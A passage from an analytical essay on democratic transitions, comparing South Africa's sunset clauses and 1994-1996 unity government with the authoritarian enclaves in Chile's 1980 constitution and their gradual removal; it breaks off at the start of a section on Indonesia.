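The ANC's leaders were already working on a similar policy document, which newspapers called "Strategic Perspectives". The first draft, which survives in the ANC's *National Working Committee Documents* (1992), went to the National Working Committee on 27 October. The committee adopted a longer version, *Negotiations: A Strategic Perspective* (1992), in mid-November, and the larger National Executive Committee adopted the final text on 25 November. Hamill treats the ANC as having adopted Slovo's proposals, and Dixon says the result was based on them "in broad outline". But the drafts changed during those four weeks, when the argument was at its fiercest.

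| | 27 October | 18 November | 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity government after the final constitution | The ANC may need to consider it, with itself and the National Party as the main members | The ANC may need to consider it, if losing parties cannot paralyse government | Same condition, and it must not delay or obstruct majority rule; the ANC rejects entrenched minority vetoes |
| Soldiers, police and civil servants | Job security and pensions | Job security and retrenchment packages, alongside restructuring and affirmative action | Same as 18 November |
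| Amnesty | General | General | General, "based on disclosure and justice" |

Almost all the additions limit what the other side would receive. The tone also hardened. In October the drafters described relations with the National Party as a mixture of cooperation and competition, but by 18 November they put conflict first. Slovo had already stated the condition about paralysis, so the drafters probably added it later to protect themselves from the charge of surrender. The condition on amnesty went beyond his proposals as Dixon and Carlin reported them. None of the three versions set a number of years or made the coalition compulsory, so in November the ANC adopted Slovo's reasoning but not yet the clause that had caused the dispute.

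The ANC's National Executive Committee accepted a government of national unity in early 1993. We the People SA describes a two-day meeting at a Johannesburg hotel, where Slovo and Jordan disagreed again and the committee seemed deadlocked. Albie Sachs, a lawyer on the committee, then suggested that de Klerk would be easier to control inside the government than "outside creating mayhem". The ANC could also ask voters for a mandate to rebuild the country, so that partners who took posts would be bound to a programme. Besides accepting a government of national unity, the committee guaranteed public servants' jobs for at least five years and agreed to consider a general amnesty. We the People SA places this in July and August 1993, but reports in Time and the Los Angeles Times (1993) show that the five-year compromise was in place by February.

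De Klerk's government gave up permanent power-sharing and, according to the Los Angeles Times, settled for a much shorter period than it had originally wanted, while the ANC accepted a coalition that it could not end at will. The agreement also set a somewhat earlier latest end date than Slovo's plan. He would have started the three to five years after the final constitution, whereas the agreement's five years ran from the first election and included the time needed to write the constitution. The ANC's October plans had allowed nine months for writing it.

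Hamill argues that Slovo's paper helped the younger ministers around Roelf Meyer, the chief negotiator, who wanted a deal with the ANC, against conservatives who hoped to defeat the ANC through an electoral alliance. Meyer later said that the agreement let his party accept eventual majority rule because the party felt sure of a role in government. But Hamill dates de Klerk's move towards the ANC from September, before the dispute over the paper began, so the proposal probably strengthened a change that had already started.

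Within the ANC's alliance, the SACP and COSATU cautiously accepted the compromise. Links' *Debate and opposition within the ANC and the Tripartite Alliance since 1994* records that the mineworkers' union called in 1993 for the alliance to end after the election, and that Gwala faced discipline for condemning the deal.

### Which predictions events could test

Slovo's easiest predictions to test were that the coalition would be temporary and that the minority would not be able to paralyse the cabinet. By 1999 it would be clear whether the sunset clause had lapsed on time and whether the majority had been able to govern.

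Slovo's claim that job security would reduce sabotage is much harder to check. South Africa had no coup, which fits his prediction, but the ANC made its promise to the whole state workforce, so there was no group without job security to compare. Other events also weakened the hard-liners. In November 1992 investigators raided a military intelligence office and found evidence of a covert campaign against the ANC. In December de Klerk dismissed sixteen officers, including two generals, and suspended seven more. Jordan could cite this evidence as proof that the army contained the people he feared, though Slovo could reply that de Klerk had removed some of them while the ANC was offering security to the rest.

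A coup or mutiny by officials with guaranteed jobs would have been strong evidence for Jordan's view. Slow obstruction would have been harder to identify, since an official who delays a reform may be hostile, badly trained or short of money. Jordan also claimed that leniency had emboldened every repressive force in history, which could already be checked against other countries' experience. The claim is too strong as a universal rule. Uruguay's officers left power in the 1980s after winning some of the assurances they wanted, and they have not retaken it. Myanmar's army, however, staged a coup in 2021, as Jordan would have expected.

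Nobody can test Slovo's judgement that waiting two more years would have been a mistake, because the ANC did not wait. Jordan's fear that bargaining would displace popular struggle is nearly as hard to test, since winning an election changes a liberation movement whatever it conceded beforehand. In *Unmandated reflections*, Thabo Mbeki, who later became president, dated the change to May 1994, when the ANC stopped being a resistance movement and became the predominant force in a unity government, with the task of rebuilding the country.

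## How South Africa's Government of National Unity worked and ended

The negotiators wrote both of Slovo's conditions into the interim constitution, which took effect on 27 April 1994, during the election. Power-sharing would have a fixed end, and the losing parties would have no power to paralyse the cabinet. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993* (1993) guaranteed the National Party an exact number of cabinet posts but gave it very little power to block a decision.

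### Dividing the cabinet

The ANC won 252 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly and the National Party won 82. Inkatha, Mangosuthu Buthelezi's mainly Zulu party, won 43. The other 23 seats went to parties that won fewer than 20 each and so were not entitled to a cabinet post.

A party with at least 80 seats could appoint a deputy president. Two parties qualified: the ANC appointed Thabo Mbeki, and the National Party, with 82 seats, appointed de Klerk. The National Party could have appointed him even with fewer than 80 seats, because the two largest parties each named a deputy if fewer than two parties reached the threshold. The threshold therefore affected the number of deputies only if a third party reached it, which would have added another.

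Section 88 allocated 27 ministries among the parties that qualified and chose to take part. The formula divided those parties' combined 377 seats by 28, one more than the number of ministries, which gave 13.46 seats per ministry, truncated to two decimal places. Each party's entitlement was its own seats divided by that figure.

| Party | Seats | Seats divided by 13.46 | Ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
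| ANC | 252 | 18.72 | 18 |
| National Party | 82 | 6.09 | 6 |
| Inkatha | 43 | 3.19 | 3 |

The whole numbers add up to 27, so there were no leftover ministries to give to the parties with the largest remaining fractions. With President Mandela and the two deputy presidents, the cabinet had 30 members, 20 of them from the ANC. The same formula applied to deputy ministers.

### Consultation without a veto

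Most of the constitution's rules on sharing the cabinet required the president to act "after consultation with" others, which meant he had to consider their views seriously and in good faith but did not need their agreement. He needed their agreement only where the constitution required him to act "in consultation with" them.

| Decision | Whose view prevailed |
|---|---|
| Number of ministries for each party | Fixed by the formula |
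| Which ministries each party received, and later changes | The president, after consulting the deputy presidents and party leaders |
| Which politician filled a minority party's ministry | That party's leader |
| Dismissing a minority party's minister for the sake of good government | The president, though the party's leader chose the successor |
| Appointing one extra minister from outside Parliament | The president, who needed the agreement of the deputy presidents and party leaders |

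The last rule, which Parliament added in 1994, gave the minority parties a veto over only one appointment. On policy, the president had to consult the deputy presidents but did not need their consent. He needed the cabinet's agreement to use most of his other powers, but the cabinet decided as a body, under its own procedures, and two-thirds of its members belonged to the ANC.

The constitution set no voting rule for the cabinet but required ministers to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit" and to take account of "the need for effective government". We the People SA describes the arrangement as majority voting with some attempt at consensus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New S. African Charter Endorses Rights for All*, the government had tried repeatedly to force the ANC to accommodate its partners but obtained only this vague wording. The government's spokesman, David Steward, still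 warned in November 1993 that an ANC-dominated cabinet would be unable to govern by itself.

The ANC had once been prepared to concede more. South African History Online's *Negotiating an end to the deadlock* records that in September 1992 it proposed a multi-party cabinet that would decide by a two-thirds majority. With the 1994 results, that rule would have made little difference, because the ANC had twenty of the cabinet's thirty votes, which is exactly two-thirds. It would have mattered if one ANC minister had dissented, or if an extra minister from outside Parliament had voted with the minority.

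The smaller parties had more leverage over the final constitution, which needed a two-thirds majority in the Constitutional Assembly, the two houses of Parliament sitting together. That meant 327 votes from the 400 members of the National Assembly and 90 senators. The ANC had 252 seats in the National Assembly but fewer than the 75 senators it needed to reach that total.

A majority could eventually overcome even this block. If the Assembly deadlocked, a panel of experts had 30 days to suggest a compromise. If that failed, a simple majority could approve a text. Once the Constitutional Court had certified it, 60 per cent of voters in a referendum could adopt it. If the referendum failed too, there would be an election, and 60 per cent of the new Assembly could then adopt a text. The ANC already had 63 per cent of the seats under proportional representation, so it could credibly threaten to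 go to the voters, though its margin above 60 per cent was small.

### In office, 1994 to 1996

The *Peace Accords Matrix*, a University of Notre Dame database that tracks how parties carry out peace agreements, lists de Klerk among the six National Party ministers. Under the constitution's formula, however, the six ministries were in addition to his post as deputy president. The database's entry *Powersharing Transitional Government* also shows that the arrangement continued through 1995, with Inkatha still in the cabinet.

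De Klerk's office gave him more status than power. The deputy presidents were normally to take turns chairing the cabinet, but Mandela had to ratify any decision made while a deputy was in the chair before it could be carried out. National Party ministers shared collective responsibility for the government's policies and had to run their departments according to cabinet policy. The president could remove any who refused, after consulting their party leader. This was roughly the control that Albie Sachs had hoped for.

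In January 1995, a dispute over indemnity for police officers showed that the National Party's six ministries could not protect its other guarantees against a determined majority. Just before the 1994 election, thousands of officers had obtained, or thought they had obtained, indemnity from prosecution. The cabinet treated the indemnities as invalid, Mandela attacked de Klerk over the affair, and de Klerk considered leaving the government. The two men reconciled within days.

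### Why the National Party left

The Constitutional Assembly passed the final constitution on 8 May 1996, just before its two-year deadline. The next day de Klerk announced that his party would withdraw from the government, and it left at the end of June, almost three years early. He complained that the new constitution did not continue joint decision-making after 1999 and that his party's influence in the cabinet was declining. He also argued that the country needed a strong opposition.

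The ANC could not have forced the National Party out by passing a new constitution. The interim constitution contained 34 principles that the final one had to satisfy, and it forbade any amendment to them. Principle XXXII required the national executive to be formed and run in substantially the same way until 30 April 1999. Principle XXXIII ruled out an earlier national election unless Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in the cabinet. No part of the new text could take effect until the Constitutional Court had certified that it complied with the principles.

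These protections bound the majority, but the beneficiaries could leave the government. In 1993 The Independent, a London newspaper, reported that the interim constitution would run for the same five years as the coalition. The final constitution replaced it sooner, but the South African Government's text of the 1996 document shows that transitional clauses kept special rules for a government of national unity in force until 30 April 1999. The National Party was therefore still legally entitled to a place in the cabinet after it no longer wanted one.

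The National Party's withdrawal did not lose the ANC any votes, and on paper it entitled the ANC to more ministries. Without the National Party's seats, the formula divides the remaining 295 seats by 28, which gives a quota of 10.53. That would entitle the ANC to 23 ministries and Inkatha to four.

De Klerk's complaint about 1999 cannot fully explain why he left the government, because he had accepted an end date three years earlier and nearly three years of the term remained. His complaint about influence is more convincing. A National Party ministry was a weaker asset than the share that outgoing rulers keep in Fearon and Francois's model, since Mandela could reassign it and its minister had to carry out the majority's policy. It was more like the payments that the model's new government can adjust at will, except that the number of posts was fixed.

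The National Party's cabinet seats may have been useful as insurance during the first two years. By mid-1996 the party had seen the final constitution, there had been no purge of officials, and it governed the Western Cape without needing a place in the national cabinet. The job and pension guarantees did not depend on its staying in government. On this view, the party gave up the seats once the greatest danger had passed. Its departure would also be expected if the seats had never been worth much.

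Inkatha's behaviour suggests that the cabinet posts were worth something to at least some parties. It had half as many ministries as the National Party and no deputy president, yet it stayed in the cabinet to the end of the term, and afterwards by invitation. The National Party was competing for voters who disliked the government it belonged to, and leaving did not win them back. In 1999, as the New National Party, it fell from 82 seats to 28, and the Democratic Party replaced it as the main opposition.

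Slovo proved right on two of the questions from 1992. After the withdrawal, the ANC governed without the National Party, contrary to Steward's warning, and the compulsory coalition ended on time.

### The coalition of 2024

South Africa formed another Government of National Unity in 2024, but it is based on a different kind of bargain. The ANC won only 159 seats in that year's election, lost its majority, and invited other parties into a coalition. The Democratic Alliance, successor to the Democratic Party, received six ministries, as many as the National Party had held in 1994.

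The Democratic Alliance's bargaining power came from the ANC's need for votes in Parliament. No constitutional formula entitled the party to those posts, and no sunset clause set a date for the coalition to end. The National Party, by contrast, had a legal right to office in a government that could win every ordinary vote without it.

### What the job guarantees protected

Two sections of the interim constitution dealt with existing staff, and neither contained the ANC's five-year promise to public servants. Section 236 kept officials employed, subject to other laws, and allowed later laws to change their terms. Section 237 required the government to reorganise the administration as soon as possible. Officials had a fairly secure claim to remain employed but a much weaker claim to a particular post.

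Officials' pay and pensions had firmer protection. The government could not reduce the salary on which an existing official's pension was based, except under laws on unfitness or incapacity. If a change in pension law harmed members of a fund, the government had to maintain the real value of the benefits they had already earned. It could not change the retirement age that applied to a public servant on 1 October 1993 without that person's consent. These protections had no sunset clause, though the constitution that contained them was itself interim.

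The negotiators also anticipated that the old government might reward its own people before leaving power. For a year after the constitution took effect, any minister could ask for a review of contracts, promotions and benefits granted to officials between 27 April 1993 and 30 September 1994. A commission chaired by a judge could reverse those it found improper or unjustified.

The guarantee covered staff of the homelands as well as the white officials Jordan had in mind. The homelands were territories that apartheid governments had set aside for black South Africans under separate administrations. The new state therefore had to merge the several overlapping bureaucracies it inherited while keeping their employees. Its army combined the old defence force with the homeland forces and the guerrilla armies whose organisations took part in the election. The president appointed its chief. Putting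 former enemies in the same force probably made the sabotage that had worried Jordan somewhat harder.

The guarantee made reform slower and more expensive, though its cost is hard to separate from that of merging the administrations. From 1996 the government offered officials voluntary severance packages, which many experienced people took. Their departure was awkward for Slovo's argument that the ANC needed the old civil service's skills. But he had also proposed compensation for retirement, which let the government remove officials without breaking its word.

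Ntlemeza (2011), in *Does South Africa still have room for the sunset clauses?*, argues that the guarantees slowed the transformation of both the state and property relations. He bases this on a remark by another ANC politician, Sankie Mthembi-Mahanyele, about Zimbabwe's sunset clauses, and doesn't estimate the delay. The claim is plausible for the state, since the clause was meant to keep officials in place.

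### Whether the bargain left economic power untouched

Ntlemeza's larger complaint, in the ANC journal *Umrabulo*, is that the settlement produced a black-controlled state and a white-owned economy. He cites COSATU figures showing that Africans made up 76 per cent of the population and received 29 per cent of income, while whites made up less than 13 per cent and received 58.5 per cent. He argues that white business had done little to share ownership and that black economic empowerment had mainly created a small new elite.

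The temporary guarantees are a poor explanation for South Africa's inequality, because neither the cabinet formula nor the staff clauses protected land, mines or companies. When Ntlemeza wrote, the compulsory coalition had been over for twelve years, and the ANC had won every national election since. He himself says that people who present the sunset clauses as permanent are serving their own interests.

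The property clause was the most important protection here, and it had no expiry date. In *Why the very DNA of most modern democracies is authoritarian in nature*, a review of Albertus and Menaldo's book, Poplak argues that the clause kept wealth in the hands of the apartheid elite, who could redistribute it as they saw fit. He notes that most of the arable land still belonged to white beneficiaries of colonial and apartheid land policy. He concedes that Albertus and Menaldo's definition of an elite-biased democracy does not fit South Africa precisely.

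The interim clause was less protective than Poplak's account suggests. The state could expropriate property for public purposes, and courts setting compensation had to consider how the owner had acquired the property as well as its market value. People who had lost land under racially discriminatory laws could claim restitution. Governments after 1994 therefore had some room to redistribute, and their choices, as well as the clause, may explain the slow progress. Still, the remaining protection was hard to remove. A proposed amendment to allow expropriation without compensation, which Poplak welcomed, failed in the National Assembly in 2021 because it did not receive two-thirds of the votes.

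One of the 34 unamendable principles expressly protected the shared cabinet, and none mentioned property by name. Yet the National Party left the cabinet after two years, while property protection became part of the final constitution and survived. A permanent rule that also appealed to investors and ordinary homeowners was worth more to wealthy South Africans than a temporary place in government. This fits Geddes's suggestion that old policies last where many citizens benefit from them.

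### Whether it averted a violent break

Ntlemeza concedes the main argument for the sunset clauses, that they broke the deadlock and made democratic elections possible. The National Party did agree to an election it expected to lose, and the army and police did not prevent it. Nobody can show that they would have acted differently without the guarantees. But the ANC gave up so little by sharing cabinet posts that even a small reduction in the risk of war would have justified it. It still made the decisions it was determined to make, and it recovered the ministries in 1996. The job guarantees cost much more, but they also covered the people with the weapons and the files, whose cooperation the ANC needed most.

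The promise of cabinet posts was not enough to bring Inkatha into the election. The party was still refusing to take part after the cabinet formula had become law, at a time of serious violence between its supporters and the ANC's. Buthelezi joined the election only on 19 April 1994, a week before voting began, when he, Mandela and de Klerk signed an agreement. It recognised the Zulu king and his kingdom in the constitution and promised international mediation on outstanding issues as soon as possible after the election.

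Inkatha received three ministries, a number anyone could calculate from the election results. The promised mediation had no set date, named mediator or penalty for delay, and it never took place. In 1995 Inkatha walked out of the Constitutional Assembly in protest, but its ministers stayed in the cabinet.

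## Chile's appointed senators, electoral rules and vetoes

Chile's military rulers wrote their own guarantees almost ten years before they left office, without negotiating with any opponent, and set no date for them to end. South Africa's National Party, by contrast, had to bargain for its cabinet seats, which came with an end date.

Pinochet took power in 1973 in a coup against the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. In 1977 he told the commission drafting a new constitution to create a "security power" through which the armed forces would help protect the basic principles of the state (Cumplido Cereceda 2006, *Reforma constitucional en Chile*). According to the government, voters approved the constitution in September 1980 by 67 per cent to 30. The government had restricted the opposition's organising and its access to the media.

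The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years as president and then required a plebiscite on the military's candidate for the next eight. The military chose Pinochet, and in October 1988 about 55 per cent of voters voted against him and 43 per cent for him. Patricio Aylwin, the candidate of the Concertación, an alliance of centre and left parties, won the presidential election of December 1989. He took office in March 1990 under a constitution that he and his allies considered illegitimate.

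The Chilean sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón called the remnants of the dictatorship "authoritarian enclaves". He thought that the transition, strictly speaking, ended when an elected government took office, but that the resulting democracy was incomplete because the constitution and its supplementary laws still contained authoritarian elements.

### What each device blocked

The constitution's original text (reproduced in Universidad de Concepción 2021) provided for 26 elected senators and nine appointed ones. The National Security Council chose four of the nine, one retired head each from the army, the navy, the air force and the Carabineros, the national police. The Supreme Court chose two of its former judges and a former comptroller general, the official who checks the legality of government decisions. The president chose a former minister and a former university rector. All nine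 served eight-year terms. Any president who had governed for six consecutive years also became a senator for life.

According to Pastor's *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System* (2004), the official argument for appointed senators was that, without constituents, they would rise above party. Pinochet chose the first nine to give the right a majority. They could help defeat any ordinary bill, including a tax bill. Amnesty bills could start only in the Senate, so the appointed senators were also well placed to defend the 1978 decree that shielded officers from prosecution.

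Chile's constitution also required a special majority to change organic laws, which covered certain subjects including elections, political parties, the courts and the central bank. Changing one took three-fifths of all the members of each chamber, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against. The constitution treated the outgoing regime's existing laws on these subjects as if they had already met this requirement, although no elected congress had voted on them. A high threshold usually restrains both sides, but the regime had written these laws before the threshold applied.

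Amending the constitution also took three-fifths of each chamber. Amendments to the chapters on basic principles, the armed forces, the Security Council and the Constitutional Tribunal needed two-thirds, then a second two-thirds vote on the same text after the next congressional election. The Tribunal could strike down bills without appeal. The Security Council appointed two of the Tribunal's seven members and the Supreme Court appointed three. Pastor notes that Pinochet oversaw the appointment of all seven before he left.

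The National Security Council had seven voting members: the president of the republic, the presidents of the Senate and the Supreme Court, and the four heads of the armed forces and police. Any two members could call a meeting. Four members were enough for both a quorum and a majority, so on paper the officers could pass a resolution alone. The Council could formally object to any authority's action that it considered a threat to national security or the institutional order, and officials had to give it any security information it requested.

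The president also needed the Council's consent to dismiss a commander. The president chose each commander from the five most senior officers for a single four-year term, but a transitional clause delayed the start of this limit, which allowed Pinochet to remain head of the army until 1998. After Aylwin's inauguration, Pinochet moved his office across the street to the Ministry of Defence and ignored the new president's hints that he should resign. Congress could impeach a general, but convicting him required a majority of all senators, and the appointed senators could vote.

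### A third of the vote and half the seats

The constitution gave each region two senators without saying how votes would become seats. The junta added the formula to the electoral law in May 1989, seven months after Pinochet lost the plebiscite, so many Chileans took it for a hurried response to the defeat. Pastor traces the idea to 1984, when Arturo Marín, the secretary of a government subcommittee on electoral law, proposed it. Marín blamed proportional representation for the breakdown of 1973. He thought it had allowed the Christian Democrats to win office with right-wing votes and then govern from the left. The defeat still mattered, because the designers already knew how each precinct had voted when they drew the district boundaries.

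The "binominal" system worked the same way for both chambers. Every district elected two members. A party or coalition could put up a list of two candidates, and each voter chose one person. The list with the most votes won the first seat, which went to its more popular candidate. The runner-up list won the second seat unless the leading list had more than twice as many votes.

Suppose 100,000 people vote and only two lists run. If the lists get 66,000 and 34,000 votes, each wins a seat, because 66,000 is less than twice 34,000. If they get 67,000 and 33,000, the leading list wins both seats. The runner-up therefore needs only a third of the vote to win half the seats, and the leading list gains no extra seat by increasing its share from a half to just under two-thirds.

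Small parties made it even easier for the runner-up list to win a seat, as the 1989 Senate election in western Santiago showed. The Concertación ran two of its best-known politicians there, Andrés Zaldívar and Ricardo Lagos.

| Candidate | List | Votes | Share | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés Zaldívar | Concertación | 408,227 | 31.3% | Yes |
| Ricardo Lagos | Concertación | 399,721 | 30.6% | No |
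| Jaime Guzmán | Right | 224,396 | 17.2% | Yes |
| Miguel Otero | Right | 199,856 | 15.3% | No |

Other lists took 5.6 per cent of the vote, so the right needed only a third of the rest, or about 31.5 per cent of the total, to win one seat. It got 32.5 per cent. The Concertación had 807,948 votes and needed more than 848,504 to win both seats. Although Lagos won 175,325 more votes than Guzmán, he lost the seat to him. Guzmán had led the drafting of the 1980 constitution.

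The formula favours whichever side comes second, and its designers had good reason to expect that their side would. Pastor cites simulations by the political scientist Patricio Navia, in which single-member districts would have given the Concertación 55 of the 60 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and all 19 in the Senate in 1989. An advisory council had proposed single-member districts for the deputies in 1980, but Pinochet's government dropped the idea before it published the constitution. The district map also helped their side, since the 20 least populous districts elected 40 deputies, while the seven largest, with about the same total population, elected 14.

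### The 1989 bargain

The opposition had won the plebiscite but could not change the constitution before the transfer of power, because only the junta could propose amendments. Carlos Cáceres, Pinochet's interior minister, negotiated on the premise that the old order would be more secure if the opposition agreed to a limited reform and voters approved it, according to Pastor. Aylwin had argued in 1984 that following the constitution's timetable meant accepting the dictatorship, but he later became the first leader of the alliance to say publicly that the opposition had to accept the constitution to regain power peacefully.

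The government agreed on 54 changes to the constitution with the Concertación and Renovación Nacional, the more moderate of the two main right-wing parties. According to Cumplido, the vote in favour was 85.7 per cent in the plebiscite of July 1989. The reform may have changed the constitution's standing more than its content. Afterwards the opposition found it harder to call the text a dictator's imposition.

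| Device | 1980 text | After the 1989 bargain | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 26 elected, 9 appointed | 38 elected, 9 appointed | Appointed and lifetime seats abolished in 2005 |
| Two-seat elections | Two senators per region, no formula | Formula in force for both chambers | Replaced in 2015 |
| Organic laws | Three-fifths | Four-sevenths | Absolute majority from 2023 |
| Specially protected chapters | Two-thirds in two successive congresses | Two-thirds, once | Four-sevenths from 2022 |
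| Security Council votes | 4 officers, 3 civilians | 4 officers, 4 civilians | Advisory body from 2005 |
| Dismissing a commander | Council must consent | Council must consent | President decides, from 2005 |

The comptroller general became the fourth civilian on the eight-member Security Council, which could now only report its concerns to the president, Congress or the Constitutional Tribunal. Decisions needed a majority of all members, or five votes, so the four officers could no longer pass a resolution without a civilian. But a president who wanted to dismiss a commander still needed the vote of at least one officer, who could be the commander himself, even if every civilian on the Council agreed.

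The extra elected senators were the opposition's largest gain, but the two-seat rule made them less valuable. The amended text, held in the online archive Archivo Chile, shows that the negotiators created the seats by dividing six regions into two constituencies each. Each new constituency elected two senators, usually one from each side.

The bargain also set Aylwin's term at four years, so he did not qualify for a lifetime seat in the Senate. The right-wing parties offered to amend the constitution to give him one, but he refused.

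### How nine votes overturned a majority

In December 1989 the Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, and the right won 16. On a party-line vote, the elected senators alone would have passed a bill 22 to 16, but it failed 25 to 22 when the nine appointed senators voted with the right.

The appointed seats and the electoral system reinforced each other. If each side won one seat in all 19 constituencies, the elected senators would split 19 to 19. To reach 24 votes, a majority of the full 47-member Senate, the Concertación had to win both seats in five constituencies. It did so in three and fell short in western Santiago, which would have been the fourth. Under the original plan it would have needed both seats in five of 13 regions, so the 1989 bargain made a majority easier to win, but still difficult.

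The appointed senators had a greater effect on organic laws, which needed four-sevenths of each chamber. Without them, the threshold would have been 22 of 38 senators and 69 of 120 deputies, exactly the numbers the Concertación had. If completely united, it could then have rewritten the electoral formula for deputies in its first year. The nine appointed senators raised the Senate threshold to 27, which left the Concertación five votes short.

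The appointed senators made less difference to constitutional amendments, because the Concertación lacked three-fifths of the elected members in either chamber. But in a fully elected Senate it would have been only one vote short. With the appointed senators included, it needed six or seven more votes, depending on how the chamber rounded the three-fifths threshold.

Aylwin asked Congress to let presidents dismiss commanders, to abolish the appointed seats and to replace the two-seat system, but he failed on all three. His successor, Eduardo Frei Ruiz-Tagle, also a member of the Concertación, could not remove the main enclaves either. Pastor concludes that the right, with the appointed senators' support, blocked every attempt at major constitutional reform under both presidents. Other constitutional changes did pass. Aylwin won elected local government and a shorter presidential term, and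 Frei won a reform of the judiciary, but none of these removed any of the right's seats or vetoes.

### Why the right agreed in 2005

Pastor wrote in 2004 that Ricardo Lagos, president since 2000, had been unable to negotiate a reform package with the right. In August 2005, Lagos promulgated Law 20.050, which removed most of the provisions that Aylwin and Frei had failed to remove.

The most persuasive explanation is that control of the appointed seats was about to shift. The constitution required new appointments every eight years, within fifteen days of a Senate election. Pinochet's selections had therefore lasted until the round after the 1997 election, and the next round was due after the election of December 2005, when Lagos would still be in office to make the president's two choices. Civilian presidents had been appointing Supreme Court judges since 1990, and the former commanders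 available to the Security Council would increasingly be men they had promoted.

Former presidents added to the shift. Frei, who had served six years, held a lifetime seat, and Lagos would qualify for one in March 2006. *2005–06 Chilean general election*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the Concertación 20 elected senators and the right 18 before that election. If those numbers had held, the two former presidents and probably Lagos's two appointees would have brought the Concertación to 24 of the Senate's 49 votes, and it would have needed only one of the other seven appointees for a majority.

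The right removed that danger by abolishing the unelected seats, and it gave up little, because its 18 senators could still deny the Concertación both four-sevenths and three-fifths of the smaller chamber. This explanation is based on what each side stood to gain, and politicians may have had other motives. Pinochet had become a less useful ally. He left the army command and entered the Senate in 1998, the year he was arrested in London, and the Supreme Court stripped him of his immunity from prosecution in 2000. The right had also narrowly lost the presidential runoff to Lagos, and a party that expects to win the presidency may well want its own president to be able to dismiss a general. But these changes were several years old by 2005, whereas the round of appointments was four months away, so the appointments better explain the date.

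The final terms also fit. Cumplido sets them out in detail:

- The Senate became a chamber of 38 elected members.
- The president could dismiss a commander by a reasoned decree after informing both chambers. He still had to choose commanders from the five most senior officers.
- Only the president could convene the Security Council, which now gave advice and no longer named senators or members of the Constitutional Tribunal.
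- All state bodies, instead of the armed forces and police alone, became responsible for guaranteeing the institutional order.
- The presidential term fell from six years to four.

The right kept the two-seat system and the supermajorities. The reform took the system for electing senators out of the constitution's main rules but required three-fifths of both chambers to replace it, while changing the rules for deputies still required four-sevenths. As Cumplido points out, neither coalition could easily win that many seats under the system it would be trying to replace.

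Lagos signed a consolidated text of the constitution in September 2005, and Cumplido, who had been Aylwin's justice minister, considered the democratisation of Chile's political system complete. Vergara, in *The Battle for Chile's Constitution*, judges the deal more harshly because it kept an electoral system that gave the minority coalition a larger share of seats than of votes. Cumplido also called that system "arbitrary", neither majoritarian nor proportional, and admitted that the Concertación had not obtained the constitution it wanted. They disagree mainly about whether a democracy with such an electoral system is complete.

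### What outlived the reform

The two-seat system lasted another ten years. Niemann Peralta (2021), in *A comprehensive approach to the study of electoral reform*, counts 26 unsuccessful efforts to change it before 2015. She argues that conditions for reform built up gradually but were not enough until particular circumstances also favoured it. Congress passed Law 20.840 under President Michelle Bachelet, and according to *Rise and fall of the Chilean binomial system*, the new rules were due to be used first in 2017. Borel, in *Reformas constitucionais e aprofundamento democrático no Chile*, calls the two-seat system the military government's last legacy in the political and electoral system.

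The supermajority requirements lasted longer. Congress lowered the threshold for constitutional amendments to four-sevenths in 2022 and the threshold for organic laws to an absolute majority of members in 2023. By then Chileans were trying to replace the whole constitution. After mass protests in October 2019, most parties agreed to a plebiscite, and in 2020 nearly four-fifths of voters supported writing a new constitution. An elected convention dominated by the left and independents wrote the first draft, which 62 per cent of voters rejected in September 2022. A council with a right-wing majority approved a second draft, which about 56 per cent rejected in December 2023.

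The amended 1980 constitution therefore remained in force. Albertus and Menaldo's point about coalitions explains this better than any veto does, because most Chileans had voted to replace the text but no majority agreed on a replacement. The constitution could now survive without special protections for the old elite, and few of those protections remained.

### Stability or delay

Those who credit the enclaves with securing democracy can point out that the army gave up the government, staged no coup afterwards, and by 2005 had accepted a president's right to dismiss its commander. Aylwin thought that bringing the right back into democratic politics would help guard against a return to dictatorship. A party that can count on more than two-fifths of the Senate has less reason to seek military intervention. The Concertación accepted the enclaves because it thought the alternative was worse.

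But the guarantees did not keep the army quiet. In 1993, while all of them were in force, the army and Pinochet, its commander, made public threats. Aylwin could not punish the threats or dismiss Pinochet, and he withdrew his August 1991 claim that the transition was complete. Pallo Jordan had feared similar behavior from South Africa's officers. Pastor adds that Aylwin's efforts to conciliate the right made the enclaves harder to remove, because the opportunity for reform faded along with the danger of a return to dictatorship.

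The guarantees ended at different times, which helps to separate the two claims. The rules that protected the army ended in 2005, while the electoral rule that mainly protected right-wing politicians lasted until 2015. During that decade, it would have been hard to defend the electoral rule as necessary to keep the army from intervening. The argument from stability is plausible for the early 1990s, though nobody can know whether the army would have accepted weaker guarantees.

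Chile after 2005 also offers evidence on whether guarantees can outlast an army's power to threaten, as Albertus and Menaldo expect and Fearon and Francois do not. The right kept its electoral advantage for ten more years because it had enough seats in Congress to prevent repeal. It owed those seats to popular support as well as to the electoral rules, since 43 per cent of voters had backed Pinochet in 1988. Fearon and Francois's model does not include an outgoing elite with that much popular support.

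The delay probably hurt poorer Chileans economically, but how much is uncertain. Albertus and Menaldo, whose book examines Chile as one of two detailed case studies, classify it after 1990 as an "elite-biased" democracy, meaning one that works under rules the old regime designed. They describe its fiscal and monetary policies as conservative and contrast it with the "popular" democracy of Allende's years, when income inequality fell. But the economy also collapsed under Allende, as they note, so the comparison makes his years look better than they were.

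The Senate arithmetic is stronger evidence, because tax bills needed only an ordinary majority and the Concertación had one among elected senators. Because of the appointed senators, it still had to negotiate with Renovación Nacional to raise taxes in 1990. The appointed senators did not prevent redistribution, but they gave the right a say in its extent. The Concertación also chose some of this caution itself, since Aylwin had made economic growth a priority and his alliance had promised to govern moderately.

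The two-seat system may also have pushed some of the conflict it was supposed to contain outside Congress. Lists outside the two main coalitions regularly won around 10 per cent of the vote in many districts but usually no seat. Cumplido warned in 2006 that parties shut out of Congress were instead working through unions and other social organisations and causing trouble for governments that way. The 2019 protests cannot confirm his warning, because they had many causes and began after the system had ended. But they started outside Congress, and the parties in Congress had to respond by offering to replace the constitution.

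## Parliamentary seats reserved for soldiers in Indonesia and Myanmar

Indonesia's officers, like Chile's, held unelected seats in parliament after their dictator left power. The Indonesian officers gave up their seats in 2004, on a timetable they had accepted in 2000. Myanmar's officers held a quarter of the seats in parliament with no end date, and still held them when they staged a coup in 2021.

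### Indonesia's timetable

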